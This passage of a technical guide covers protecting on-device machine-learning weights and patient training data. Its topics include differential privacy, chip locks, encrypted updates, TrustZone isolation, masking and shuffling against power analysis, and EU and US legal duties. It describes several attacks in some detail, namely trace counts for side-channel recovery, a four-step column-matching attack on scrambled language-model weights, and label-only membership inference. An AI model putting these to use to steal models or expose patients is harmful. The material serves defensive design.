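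The new system collects all the data before training starts, so it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone took part at most three times, compared with eight in the old system. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate of corrections were about the same as with the existing model.

Daly and colleagues describe the new privacy budget as three times smaller. They measure it by ρ, a quantity that adds up neatly over many updates and converts roughly to epsilon as

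ε ≈ ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

The privacy budget fell from ρ = 0.641 to 0.215. At the delta used for the earlier keyboard models, this lowers epsilon from about 8.3 to 4.7, a drop of less than half.

Google has also released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights and an epsilon of 2. *VaultGemma* reports that the extraction test found no memorised text. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. The protection is therefore much weaker for a person whose details appear on many web pages.

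VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. Their scores on a test of social reasoning were much closer, at 46% and 49%. Private training may well reduce accuracy most when a model has to recall rare facts. Some of the difference comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training, so the scores don't show the effect of private training alone.

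Private pretraining doesn't protect records added later, so a maker that adapts VaultGemma to private messages needs a second privacy guarantee for those messages. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), presented at a conference that June, describes a way to fine-tune Gemma models privately with JAX Privacy, the open-source library that Google used for VaultGemma.

Physics World reports that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy, and *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* notes that most deployed models of any kind have no formal privacy protection.

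## Protecting the weights on the device

Private training limits what a stolen model can reveal about its training data. Protections on the device are meant to prevent the theft or make it slower and more expensive. They also protect the maker's investment in the model, which private training does not. But all units share the same weights, so a failure on one unit is enough to expose the patients whose data trained the model.

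### Locks, signatures and updates on microcontrollers

Locking the debugging port takes no memory or computing time, and it stops anyone who has only a standard chip programmer. A buyer may still get past it by fault injection. The lock also covers less on the smallest chips. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that on chips with a Cortex-M0+, one of Arm's simplest processors, STMicroelectronics' readout protection covers the flash but not the working memory. An attacker could read any weights the program has copied or decrypted there. The maker should check which memory the lock covers before choosing a chip.

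A buyer who can't read the flash from outside the chip may try to install a program that reads it. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. The factory writes the maker's public key permanently into the chip, and the chip then starts a program only if the program's digital signature matches that key. Huckelberry and colleagues say common microcontrollers offer secure boot with little overhead. Secure boot doesn't hide the weights from someone who can already read the flash.

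Updates need the same signature check. Huckelberry and colleagues describe an update system that checks only for transmission errors, so anyone who knows the format could send the device their own program. SUIT, an internet standard for updating small devices, requires a signature but makes encryption optional, so the maker has to turn encryption on to keep the weights secret. In RIOT-ML, a small operating system adapted for machine learning, the SUIT, network and encryption code takes about 55 kB of storage. With the example classifier's weights, the total is about 98 kB of the STM32F3's 256 kB. RIOT-ML can also replace a single layer, but each partial update gives attackers another version of the model to compare.

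Huckelberry and colleagues doubt that chips of this size can run TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeat this doubt in their review. However, the survey's own figures suggest that some may be able to. A common TLS library takes 45 to 300 kB of storage and a 16 kB buffer, and the network software it runs on needs another 40 kB of storage and tens of kilobytes of working memory. On a board with 1 MB of flash, the keyword spotter described earlier leaves 312 kB of storage and 102 kB of working memory free, which should be enough for a small TLS setup. The STM32F3 has only 40 kB of working memory, so it probably can't run one.

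The wearable may not need TLS. It can receive a signed and encrypted file through the owner's phone, and AES and key agreement each take only about 1 kB of code. Encrypting the file also protects it better than TLS, which hides an update from eavesdroppers but delivers it in readable form to anyone who can pose as a customer's device.

### Encrypted flash and separate keys

If the weights are on a separate flash chip, an attacker can read them without touching the processor. Some microcontrollers prevent this by keeping the external flash encrypted and decrypting it as the processor reads it. The usual method generates a stream of bits from a secret key and flips each data bit where the stream has a 1. If a weight is 43, or 00101011 in binary, and the stream at that address is 10110001, the flash holds 10011010.

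Chips with dedicated decryption hardware can decrypt weights without using working memory and with little added delay. Huckelberry and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about these chips when they consider memory encryption most likely too demanding for tiny devices. The encryption can still fail if the maker encrypts an update with the same key and starting value as the old firmware. An attacker can then compare the two encrypted images bit by bit, which cancels out the keystream and shows where the old and new weights differ. A program running on the chip may also be able to read the decrypted weights, so the maker also needs secure boot.

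If all units share one key, an attacker who extracts it can decrypt every update file, including future ones. Giving each device its own key avoids this. The maker encrypts the update once with a random 16-byte key, then encrypts that key separately for each device. With AES Key Wrap, one of the methods SUIT supports, each encrypted key takes 24 bytes, so 100,000 of them take 2.4 MB.

Giving each unit its own key protects future models better than the current one. An attacker who breaks into a unit still gets the weights on it, but the maker can stop sending updates to any unit it knows someone has broken into. Some chips also accept an encrypted image at the factory, so the company that programs them never handles the weights in readable form.

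### Isolation on a microcontroller

A flaw in other software, such as the Bluetooth code, could let a remote attacker read the weights without opening the device. TrustZone, Arm's trusted execution environment, divides a chip into a secure world and a normal world, and the hardware blocks normal-world programs from accessing secure memory. Newer microcontrollers with a Cortex-M33 have TrustZone, but the STM32F3, which has an older Cortex-M4, does not. Huckelberry and colleagues say that tiny devices lack it, but their examples are the Cortex-M0 and M0+.

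Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *IP Protection in TinyML*, ran seven models in the secure world of a Cortex-M33 chip with 512 kB of flash and 256 kB of working memory. The models took up 145 to 420 kB of flash. When a whole model fitted in secure memory, protection slowed it by 0.0026% on average. When it didn't fit, the system kept some layers encrypted on a memory card and swapped data in and out. With memory split into fixed halves for the secure and non-secure worlds, this slowed the models by 15% on average.

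Wang and colleagues then cut the overhead by 40%, mainly by dividing the memory according to need, loading one layer while computing another, and making the models smaller. A smaller model would also run faster without protection, so the 40% doesn't come only from more efficient protection. Shrinking the model also means retraining it, so the maker would have to repeat the privacy tests. None of this is necessary for the example classifier, whose 43 kB of weights would easily fit in the secure world.

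The design assumes an attacker who controls the normal-world software but doesn't attack the hardware. Wang and colleagues exclude physical and side-channel attacks, the kinds a buyer of the device is most likely to try. TrustZone also doesn't encrypt memory, as Huckelberry and colleagues note, so someone could read weights from the wires to an external memory chip.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking protects against power analysis by splitting each weight into random parts. Suppose a weight is 43. For one prediction, the chip draws the random number 200 and uses the parts 200 and 99, because their sum, 299, leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 256. If the input is 3, it calculates 3 × 200 = 600 and 3 × 99 = 297. The total is 897, which leaves a remainder of 129, or 3 × 43. The parts are different for the next prediction, so the power used for either product no longer reveals the weight.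 (Real code would use a larger number than 256, because the sums in the first layer can reach about four million.)

Masking splits each value into two random parts that add up to it, which at least doubles the number of multiplications. ReLU is harder to mask because neither part alone shows whether the full sum is negative. An attacker can also combine measurements of both parts from the same prediction, although this takes many more traces.

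Huckelberry and colleagues think masking is likely infeasible on tiny devices. They cite research in which masking one step of AES either doubled the computing time or required more than 64 kB of tables. In the worst case they cite, masking took over seven times as many clock cycles and 11 times as much working memory.

Masking would be practical for the example classifier even at those worst-case figures. At 10 clock cycles per multiplication and 72 MHz, a prediction takes about 6 milliseconds. Masking would multiply that by seven, to 42 milliseconds, which is 0.4% of the time if the wearable makes a prediction every ten seconds. The memory for the first layer's inputs and outputs would grow by a factor of 11, from 384 bytes to about 4 kB. The same factor would increase the keyword spotter's working memory from 216 kB to 2.4 MB, which is more than any of the microcontroller boards in the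 survey has.

Shuffling leaves the weights whole but performs the multiplications in a random order. A first-layer unit has 256 of them, so a given weight is used at a particular moment in only one of 256 predictions on average. This makes the correlation between the attacker's guess and the power measurement 256 times weaker, which raises the number of traces needed by a factor of about 256² = 65,536. Fillo and colleagues needed 171 traces to recover one weight on an unprotected chip, and with shuffling they would need about 11 million. But an attacker who adds up the power over all 256 moments needs only about 256 times as many traces as on an unprotected chip, or 44,000. Shuffling alone therefore only delays a determined buyer, who could collect that many in five days at one prediction every ten seconds.

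A simpler remedy for the timing attack on the fitness tracker is to make ReLU take the same time for every input. A few instructions can compute ReLU without branching, and the example classifier applies it 224 times per prediction, so the extra computation is negligible. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that constant-time activation functions require a lot of computation, but that may be true only of complicated functions.

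Chip designers can also disguise power use with built-in voltage regulators. In one test described by Huckelberry and colleagues, randomly varying the voltage defeated an attacker who had 200,000 power traces of a cipher. Most ordinary microcontrollers don't offer this protection yet.

### Several sets of weights on an Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU performs many multiplications at once and accepts only a fixed set of operations, so a maker can't add masking or shuffling to it. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) instead trained several interchangeable versions of each layer, penalizing versions that were too similar. The device picked one version of each layer at random for every prediction. With two versions of each of two layers, the chip can run 2² = 4 different networks. An attacker's traces then mix measurements of different weights.

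Their results show the cost of this protection:

| Network | Versions per protected layer | Accuracy before / after | Prediction time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer digit classifier | 2 | 96.6% / 97.2% | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Two-layer digit classifier | 8 | 96.6% / 96.1% | 5.1 times | 4.3 times |
| Small photograph classifier | 2 | 72.4% / 71.9% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers protected | 3 | 87.4% / 87.1% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

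Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with a t-test like the one described earlier, but they compared fixed and random inputs instead of weights. With two versions, the peak value for the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101, while the first layer's fell only from 155 to 152. They explain that the defence hides weights, not inputs, and that most of the first layer's signal comes from the inputs. The test therefore doesn't show how well the defence protects first-layer weights, which make up 76% of the example classifier.

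With eight very different versions, the t-values for most of the second layer fell below the usual warning level of 4.5. However, that test used 20,000 traces, and the earlier one used 100,000. For a steady leak, the t-value grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a value of 4.5 at 20,000 traces would be about 10 at 100,000.

The defence could also make a privacy attack easier if someone copies the device's memory. All the versions were trained on data from the same patients, and Li and colleagues found that comparing versions of a model can reveal far more about membership than any single version. A maker that uses this defence should test all the versions together.

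### Running part of a network in isolation on phones and boards

Phones and edge boards often have TrustZone too, but their secure memory is usually small and the secure world can't easily use the graphics chip. A model as small as the example classifier can run there in full. Larger models need special system software. Huang and colleagues describe one such system, TZ-LLM, which runs whole language models in the secure world with access to the phone's AI chip. It increases the wait for the first token by 5.2% to 28.3% and the time for later tokens by 1.3% to 4.9%. But they note that phones still lack widely adopted tools for app developers to run models this way.

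Many designs therefore isolate only part of the network:

- DarkneTZ measures how much each layer reveals about the training data and runs the most sensitive layers in the secure world. The other layers run outside it, unprotected.
- ShadowNet changes the weights of the linear layers before sending them to the graphics chip. The secure world then corrects the results and runs the nonlinear steps itself.
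- TEESlice begins with a public network and adds small private parts, called slices. The slices run in the secure world, and the public network does most of its work on the graphics chip.

Hiding only the sensitive layers works poorly if the product started from a public model. Suppose a maker adapts a public ten-layer network using patients' records and hides the last two layers. An attacker can copy the eight exposed layers, add the public model's last two, and retrain the combined model on a little data. The exposed layers have also learned from the patients' records. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) tested existing partition designs against model theft and membership inference and found exploitable weaknesses.

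*No Privacy Left Outside* proposes TEESlice, which splits the network before private training begins. If the maker freezes the public part and trains only the private slices on patient data, the exposed weights contain nothing about the patients. The secure world then has to protect only the slices, and the paper reports little loss of accuracy. This is the most convincing partition design for privacy, although the finished model's answers can still reveal whether a patient's data was used in training.

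Which layers to hide is less clear for a network trained entirely on private data. Nasr and colleagues found that gradients from later layers reveal more about membership, which is a reason to hide those layers. But Feldman and Zhang found that most memorisation in image classifiers happened in earlier layers. The example classifier is small enough to fit entirely in the secure world, so all its layers can be hidden.

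TensorShield selects smaller pieces of a network to protect. Huang and colleagues report that it protects the network almost as well as running everything in the secure world and is up to 25 times faster than earlier designs. It first has to measure the hardware, which takes between 23 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes.

### Attacks on scrambled weights

Like ShadowNet, several newer designs give the graphics chip scrambled weights and let the secure world undo the effect on the results. The scrambling has to be simple to undo. Adding a different random number to each weight would hide the weights well, but calculating the correction would take as much work as the original layer.

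Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published designs scramble a table of weights W with some or all of the same four operations:

scrambled W = (W + S + L) × D × Π.

S changes a small share of the weights, L adds a simple repeating pattern, D multiplies each column by its own number, and Π changes the order of the columns. None of these operations mixes the original columns together, so an attacker can match them to columns in the public model. For example, if D multiplies the column (2, 4, 1) by 3, the result is (6, 12, 3), which has the same proportions and is easy to pair with the public model's matching column, (2.1, 3.9, 1.0).

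The attack by Zhou and colleagues has four main steps:

1. Record several scrambled copies of the same weights. Many designs change the scrambling regularly for safety, which gives the attacker these copies.
2. Compare the copies to put their columns in the same order, then find and remove the added pattern L.
3. Match the columns to the public model to restore their original order and approximate size.
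4. Retrain the result on no more than 1% as much data as the maker used.

They tested the attack on image and language classifiers with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the stolen copies were 90.3% to 90.6% accurate when the defender used one of five published designs, and 90.0% accurate when the defender used all four operations. An attacker with the unscrambled weights reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same small dataset reached 62.5%.

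Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, not privacy leakage. In a detailed test of the combined scrambling, though, they removed the added pattern almost perfectly and put every column back in the right place. A recovery this close would probably preserve much of the information the weights hold about individuals. The attack is harder if the maker trains from a secret random start, because the attacker then has no public model to match the columns against.

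Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger design that mixes columns and rows. Against the same attack, it reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, about the same as for copies made without the scrambled weights. On one task, the copy was still 66.9% accurate, compared with 51.2% without them. They did not adapt the attack to the new design and don't claim that it is secure against every attack. The design is also slow. In their prototype, one block of a language model took 903 milliseconds, of which the graphics chip's calculations took less than 5. The older designs they timed were about as slow.

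Other designs add random noise to hide the data they pass to the graphics chip. Some calculate the noise in advance and reuse it to save time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes attacks on this shortcut, tested on server hardware.

*Amulet* (2025) presents a method for scrambling a model and proves that the scrambled model reveals nothing about the original weights. With this method, predictions take up to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected graphics chip. The proof covers only the scrambled weights, so the maker still has to test what the model's answers reveal.

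### Isolation aimed at membership inference

Few of these designs specifically target membership inference. In *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*, Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues (2024) divided large sensitive layers into pieces that fit in the secure memory of a Raspberry Pi 3B+. This prevents an attacker from calculating the gradients, which requires the weights. They also quantised the networks to weaken attacks that use the outputs. For three image classifiers, the accuracy of gradient-based attacks fell by 28.8%, 11% and 35.3%, and that of output-based attacks by 18.5%, 13.4% and 29.6%.

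The drop in the success of gradient-based attacks makes sense, but the drop for output-based attacks is larger than most other quantisation experiments would suggest. A maker that uses this method should therefore run LiRA on the model's scores. The Raspberry Pi 3 is also better for measuring speed than for proving security, because it lacks the hardware to protect secure memory properly.

### Obfuscation and hidden scores

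App developers who can't use the secure world often rely on obfuscation, which makes a model harder to find or understand. ModelObfuscator renames layers, hides their weights inside program code and adds misleading connections. Huang and colleagues report that it slows predictions by about 1%, needs about 20% more working memory and adds 3.2 to 59.8 MB to the app. Attackers can get around it by observing the app as it runs. With a successor, DynaMO, the share of weights extracted by such an attack fell from 98.76% to 52.52%, but working memory use rose by 28.1%. An attacker who gets half the weights may still learn a lot about the training records.

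NNSplitter changes 0.002% of the weights and keeps the true values in secure hardware. Without those values, the model's accuracy falls to 10%, so a stolen copy would be of little use to a competitor. But the other 99.998% of the weights remain exposed, along with most of the patient information they contain. Zhou and colleagues also broke this design, among others.

Another approach, MMGuard, ties a model to its app, so that the weights unpack correctly only with a key derived from the app's signature. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up. But the check runs on the attacker's own phone, where a skilled attacker can watch the app unpack the weights.

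Makers sometimes hide the model's confidence scores and show only the winning class. This adds no overhead and slows attempts to copy the model through queries, but it protects privacy only weakly. An attacker can add slight noise to copies of a heart trace and use the number that keep the same label as a rough confidence score. Suppose the trace of a patient in the training data keeps its label in 95 of 100 noisy copies, while a similar stranger's trace keeps its label in only 60. At one prediction every ten seconds, testing 100 copies takes about 17 minutes.

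The label-only attack in Sanjaya and Mishra's digit experiment worked even though the scores were hidden, and anyone with the weights can calculate the scores. Rounding or hiding the scores is therefore no reason to skip the tests with full scores.

### Keeping part of the model on a server

A maker can also keep some layers off the device. If the example classifier's last two layers ran on a server, the wearable would send 64 numbers per prediction instead of 256 readings. A thief would get an incomplete model, and the server could limit how many queries each device makes. But the device would still hold 40,960 of the 43,328 weights, or 95%, including the early layers, which may hold much of the memorised detail.

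Keeping the first layer on the server would remove 76% of the weights from the device, but the wearable would then have to send the full heart trace. Either way, the product stops working without a connection and the wearer gives up some privacy. Attackers could learn something about the wearer's heartbeat even from the 64 numbers, since inputs have been reconstructed from similar partly processed signals. A server split is therefore a better choice for a maker that mainly wants to prevent copying than for one that wants to protect patients.

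### Watermarks

A watermark helps a model's maker prove that someone else's product contains the model. The maker teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret pattern, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph. If a suspect product gives the same answer to the same pattern, it probably contains a copy of the model.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds watermarks to finished Android models without retraining them. It worked on 327 of 403 apps. In laboratory tests, the watermarked models gave the preset answer for more than 80% of marked images, above the 40% needed to claim ownership. The watermark reduced normal accuracy by less than 1 percentage point when there was plenty of suitable data, but by up to 12.8 points when there was only synthetic data.

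The watermarks survived three attacks that trained a copy on the model's outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did not test removal by retraining or pruning, arguing that models on phones can't be trained. That assumption is too optimistic, because their own tool makes such models editable and the REOM tool allows their gradients to be computed again. According to the phone survey, a thief can also disrupt a watermark by converting the model to another format or changing how the app handles inputs and outputs.

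THEMIS has to extract models before it can watermark them, and it extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted ones (90%). An earlier tool extracted only a third of them. This is further evidence that encrypting a model in an app may not protect it for long.

A watermark doesn't help the patients, because it only becomes useful after someone has stolen the model. It also needs particular care in a medical product, because it is designed to make the model give a wrong answer to inputs that contain a secret pattern. The maker of a heart monitor would have to show that electrical noise or a loose electrode can't produce that pattern.

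### Matching protections to devices and attackers

| Protection | Devices | Attacker it stops or slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked debugging port | Microcontrollers | Buyer or thief with a standard programmer | Fault injection and power measurements |
| Secure boot | Microcontrollers, phones, boards | Anyone trying to install their own program | Direct reading of the flash |
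| Signed and encrypted updates | All | Eavesdropper, or buyer who downloads the update file | Theft of the key or of weights already on a device |
| Encrypted factory image | Microcontrollers that support it | Supplier that programs the chips | Attacks on finished units |
| On-the-fly decryption | Microcontrollers with external flash | Buyer or thief who reads the flash chip | Programs running on the processor |
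| Whole model in the secure world | Newer microcontrollers, phones, boards | Remote attacker or app that exploits other software | Physical measurements and the model's answers |
| Masking and shuffling | Microcontrollers with small models | Buyer who measures power | Direct reading of the flash and the model's answers |
| Several versions of each layer | Edge TPU boards | Buyer who measures power | Comparison of the versions after a memory copy |
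| Public network with isolated private slices | Phones, boards | App with privileged access | The model's answers |
| Scrambled weights | Phones, boards | App with privileged access but no public model to compare | Column matching, if the original model is public |
| Obfuscation or binding to an app | Phones | Casual copier | Buyer who observes the app as it runs |
| Hidden scores | All | Remote user, slightly | Repeated queries and anyone with the weights |
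| Some layers on a server | Connected devices | Buyer or thief who wants a working copy | Patient information in the layers on the device |
| Watermark | All | None, but it helps the maker prove theft | All privacy attacks |

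## Deciding whether to release the model, and acting after a leak

No test can show that a model leaks nothing, so the maker has to decide how much leakage is acceptable. The law limits that choice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. If the example classifier's weights are personal data, selling the wearable gives every customer health data about 2,000 patients. The maker would need both a legal basis for that and one of the narrow exceptions for health data. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to them.

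### Whether weights are personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), such a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract their personal data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the maker or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and what else the attacker may know.

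The EDPB requires the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model to be "insignificant" for every person, so a low average is not enough, but it gives no numerical threshold. It lists membership inference and reconstruction among the attacks a maker might test, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that test covers.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) had taken the opposite view, arguing that language models store no personal data. Training splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights record only how fragments relate to one another. The commissioner accepts that attacks sometimes extract training text. But when deciding whether data is personal, EU case law counts only lawful methods that take reasonable effort, and the commissioner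 doubts that these attacks qualify. On this view, nobody can demand deletion from the model itself, and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

This argument fits the example classifier poorly. The network does not break heart traces into fragments shared by many people, and a first-layer unit can hold a scaled copy of one patient's trace. An attack also takes modest effort, since training 256 shadow models takes just over four hours. The Hamburg paper sets membership inference aside because inferring that a record was in the training data does not show that the model stores it. For patients of a heart clinic, however, being in the training data can by itself reveal a diagnosis.

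The point about lawful methods is stronger, because some countries may forbid breaking a chip's lock. Such a ban would not help a maker whose update file anyone can read.

Later rulings have not settled the question. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded records can be personal data for a company that can identify the people in them, but not necessarily for a recipient that can't. For a wearable, this makes what buyers can find out especially important. Two copyright rulings from November 2025 reached different conclusions. A Munich court held that a language model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised, while London's High Court held that an image model's weights were not a copy of its training photographs.

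The definition of personal data may also change. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025, but in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the current definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until a court ruling or a new law changes the test, a maker is safer following the EDPB's version.

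### When anyone can buy the device

The EDPB says regulators may expect different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and a public one that unknown people can attack in unknown ways. A model in a wearable that anyone can buy is closer to the public one, even if the maker never publishes the weights. Readout protection makes theft less likely, but one buyer who gets past it can post the weights online. The maker should therefore assess the model as if it had published the weights.

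The maker should also keep records of the assessment. The EDPB's list of what to record includes the expected attackers, the protections used in training, who tested the model and how, the results, and the ratio of training data to weights. If the records don't show that the protections worked, a regulator may find that the maker failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### How health-data centres check models

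Institutions that run trusted research environments already make this kind of release decision. These environments are secure computer systems where approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as hospital data. Staff check every result before it leaves the system, and several British centres have worked on extending these checks to trained models.

DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) advises centres to withhold some people's records from the researchers so that staff can use them to check the model's claimed accuracy and run attacks on it. Staff should also read the training code, refuse file formats they can't inspect, and compare the size of the model with the size of its data. The size comparison catches models that accidentally contain their training data, which is common because some software saves the data inside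 the model file.

Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, adapted older rules for statistical tables and regressions. The example classifier does badly on the simple checks:

| Check | Criterion | Example classifier |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Orders of magnitude smaller than the training data | 43 kB against 512 kB, about 12 times smaller |
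| Records and weights | At least 10 more records than weights | 2,000 records and 43,328 weights |
| Certainty | No class has a probability below k / number of records, where k is the smallest permitted group | With k = 10 the limit is 0.5%, so any prediction above 95.5% fails |

Most neural networks would fail the second check, and any confident classifier would fail the third, so these failures are better treated as a reason to run the full attacks than as grounds for automatic refusal. Passing does not prove that a model is safe either. Preen and Smith tested about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. They found that tree-based models that failed the structural checks nearly always showed some leakage under LiRA, but many that passed did too.

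Some of that apparent leakage could be luck, so they also calculate how often random guessing would do as well. Suppose an attack on 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members flags 30 members and 20 non-members. Picking 50 of those 4,000 people at random would include at least 30 members about 10% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a leak. If the attack flags 40 members and 20 non-members, the chance of random guessing doing as well falls below 1%. At very low false-positive rates, only a few hundred of their combinations passed this test.

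SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for these centres, automates much of the work. Smith, Preen and colleagues describe its two parts in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022). One warns researchers about risky settings before training, using limits that each centre chooses. The other attacks the finished model. A sample report in the SACRO-ML documentation gives the verdict "Do not allow release" to a decision tree that allows leaves with a single record, when the recommended minimum is five.

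The tools also test attribute inference in a way that allows for what the model has legitimately learned. The attack tries to fill in one missing value for people inside and outside the training set:

attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of other records guessed correctly.

If an attack correctly infers whether someone has a pacemaker for 12% of training patients and 8% of other patients, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues count any ratio above 1 as a leak, but if the groups are small, the maker should check that the difference is not due to chance.

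A device maker can also use these tools. Version 2.0.1 of SACRO-ML, from September 2026, can run some attacks using only a file of predicted probabilities, so the maker can test scores from the 8-bit model on the chip. According to the documentation, the test data should amount to at least 20% of the original set, and preferably 30% to 50%, and users should not rely on these attacks for models that contain training records, such as nearest-neighbour models.

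Newer guidance puts more weight on context. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts projects by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model that classifies heart patients and is sold to the public would rank high on both. In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues advise centres to export as few models as possible and let outsiders query them on a secure server instead. At their small public workshop, 82% of participants were happy for their data to train a model inside such a centre, but only 12% outside one.

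### What the maker can't undo

The maker can't recall a copied model. It can withdraw the wearable from shops and replace the weights on every unit it can reach, but neither step affects a copy on someone else's computer.

Updates also fail to reach many units, because some wearables never connect to a phone and some owners refuse updates. If the maker has sold 100,000 units and 85% install an update, 15,000 still carry the old weights, and an attacker needs only one of them.

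If a patient asks for deletion, the maker can delete the record and train a new model without it, but devices that are offline, lost or resold may keep the old model. The new model may also make the patient easier to identify, because an attacker can compare it with the old one. To reduce this risk, the maker could combine several deletions with other changes to the training data, then test what the old and new versions reveal together. It should also tell patients before they join that it can't remove the influence of their data from units already sold.

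### A decision for the example classifier

Suppose the maker has tested three versions of the example classifier: one with ordinary training and two with differential privacy. The results below are invented, and the release limits are judgements, not legal or scientific standards. The maker should set these limits before seeing any results.

| Result | Limit for release | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
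|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records or confirmed reconstructions | None | None | None | None |
| Members found at 1% false positives | At most 2% | 9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Highest advantage for any one patient | At most 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on new patients | At least 90% | 92% | 90.4% | 81% |
| Rare rhythms recognised | At least 80% | 86% | 82% | 47% |

The 2% limit is based on the example of the insurer who knows which 200 customers visited the clinic, half of whom joined the study. If the attack finds 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged customer has a 67% chance of being in the training set, compared with 50% before the test. If it finds 9% of members at the same false-positive rate, the chance rises to 90%. A maker whose data came from an HIV clinic might choose a stricter limit.

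The advantage limit reflects the EDPB's concern for every individual. The ordinary model fails because of its most exposed patient, even though most patients are much harder to detect. Among 2,000 patients, the highest value would be roughly 0.05 by chance alone.

**Release after private retraining.** The version with an epsilon of 8 passes every limit. It exposes 26 patients at a 1% false-positive rate, barely more than guessing would. The decision still depends partly on how good the attacks were, because the exact mathematical bound on exposure for these settings is about 25%. With an epsilon of 1, the bound is 2.0%, so the guarantee alone would satisfy the membership limit, but that version misses more than half of the rare rhythms.

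The maker could have released the ordinary model without retraining it if the attack had found, say, 1.5% of members and the attack's advantage had not exceeded 0.10 for any patient. The maker would still have locked the flash and encrypted updates.

If the version with an epsilon of 8 had recognised only 60% of rare rhythms, neither private version would be good enough to sell. The maker could then collect more patients' data or run the ordinary model on its own server. The server would protect the weights and let the maker replace the model after a deletion request, but wearers would lose some privacy and could not use the product offline. The maker would also have to limit queries and test what the answers reveal.

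Even if the model stays within every limit, the maker must respect what the patients agreed to. If their consent covered only research inside a hospital, the maker needs new permission or different data.

### Acting after a leak

If someone publishes the weights or a successful attack, the maker should first reproduce the attack on the file it shipped and work out which patients the attack exposes. Meanwhile, it can pause sales and downloads of that version. A safer replacement protects against future theft from updated units.

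Where the GDPR applies, the maker must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the maker must also tell the patients. It may hold only coded records, so it should agree in advance with the clinic on how the clinic will contact patients. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the package under negotiation would change how companies report data incidents.

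Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of most connected products to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

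These duties may not cover the most likely attack on the weights, in which a buyer reads the flash of their own wearable. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission, and here the buyer is the owner. The maker might still have to report the theft as a severe security incident. The Act also exempts products covered by the EU's medical device rules, so it applies to a doorbell camera but generally not to a wearable sold to diagnose heart conditions. The medical device rules require reports of serious harm to health, which a privacy leak alone would rarely cause.

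The closest US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. An applicant must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The applicant must also provide regular updates, and urgent ones for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use defines patient harm as physical injury or damage to health and excludes the loss of confidential information, so a leak about the 2,000 training patients would not count as patient harm.
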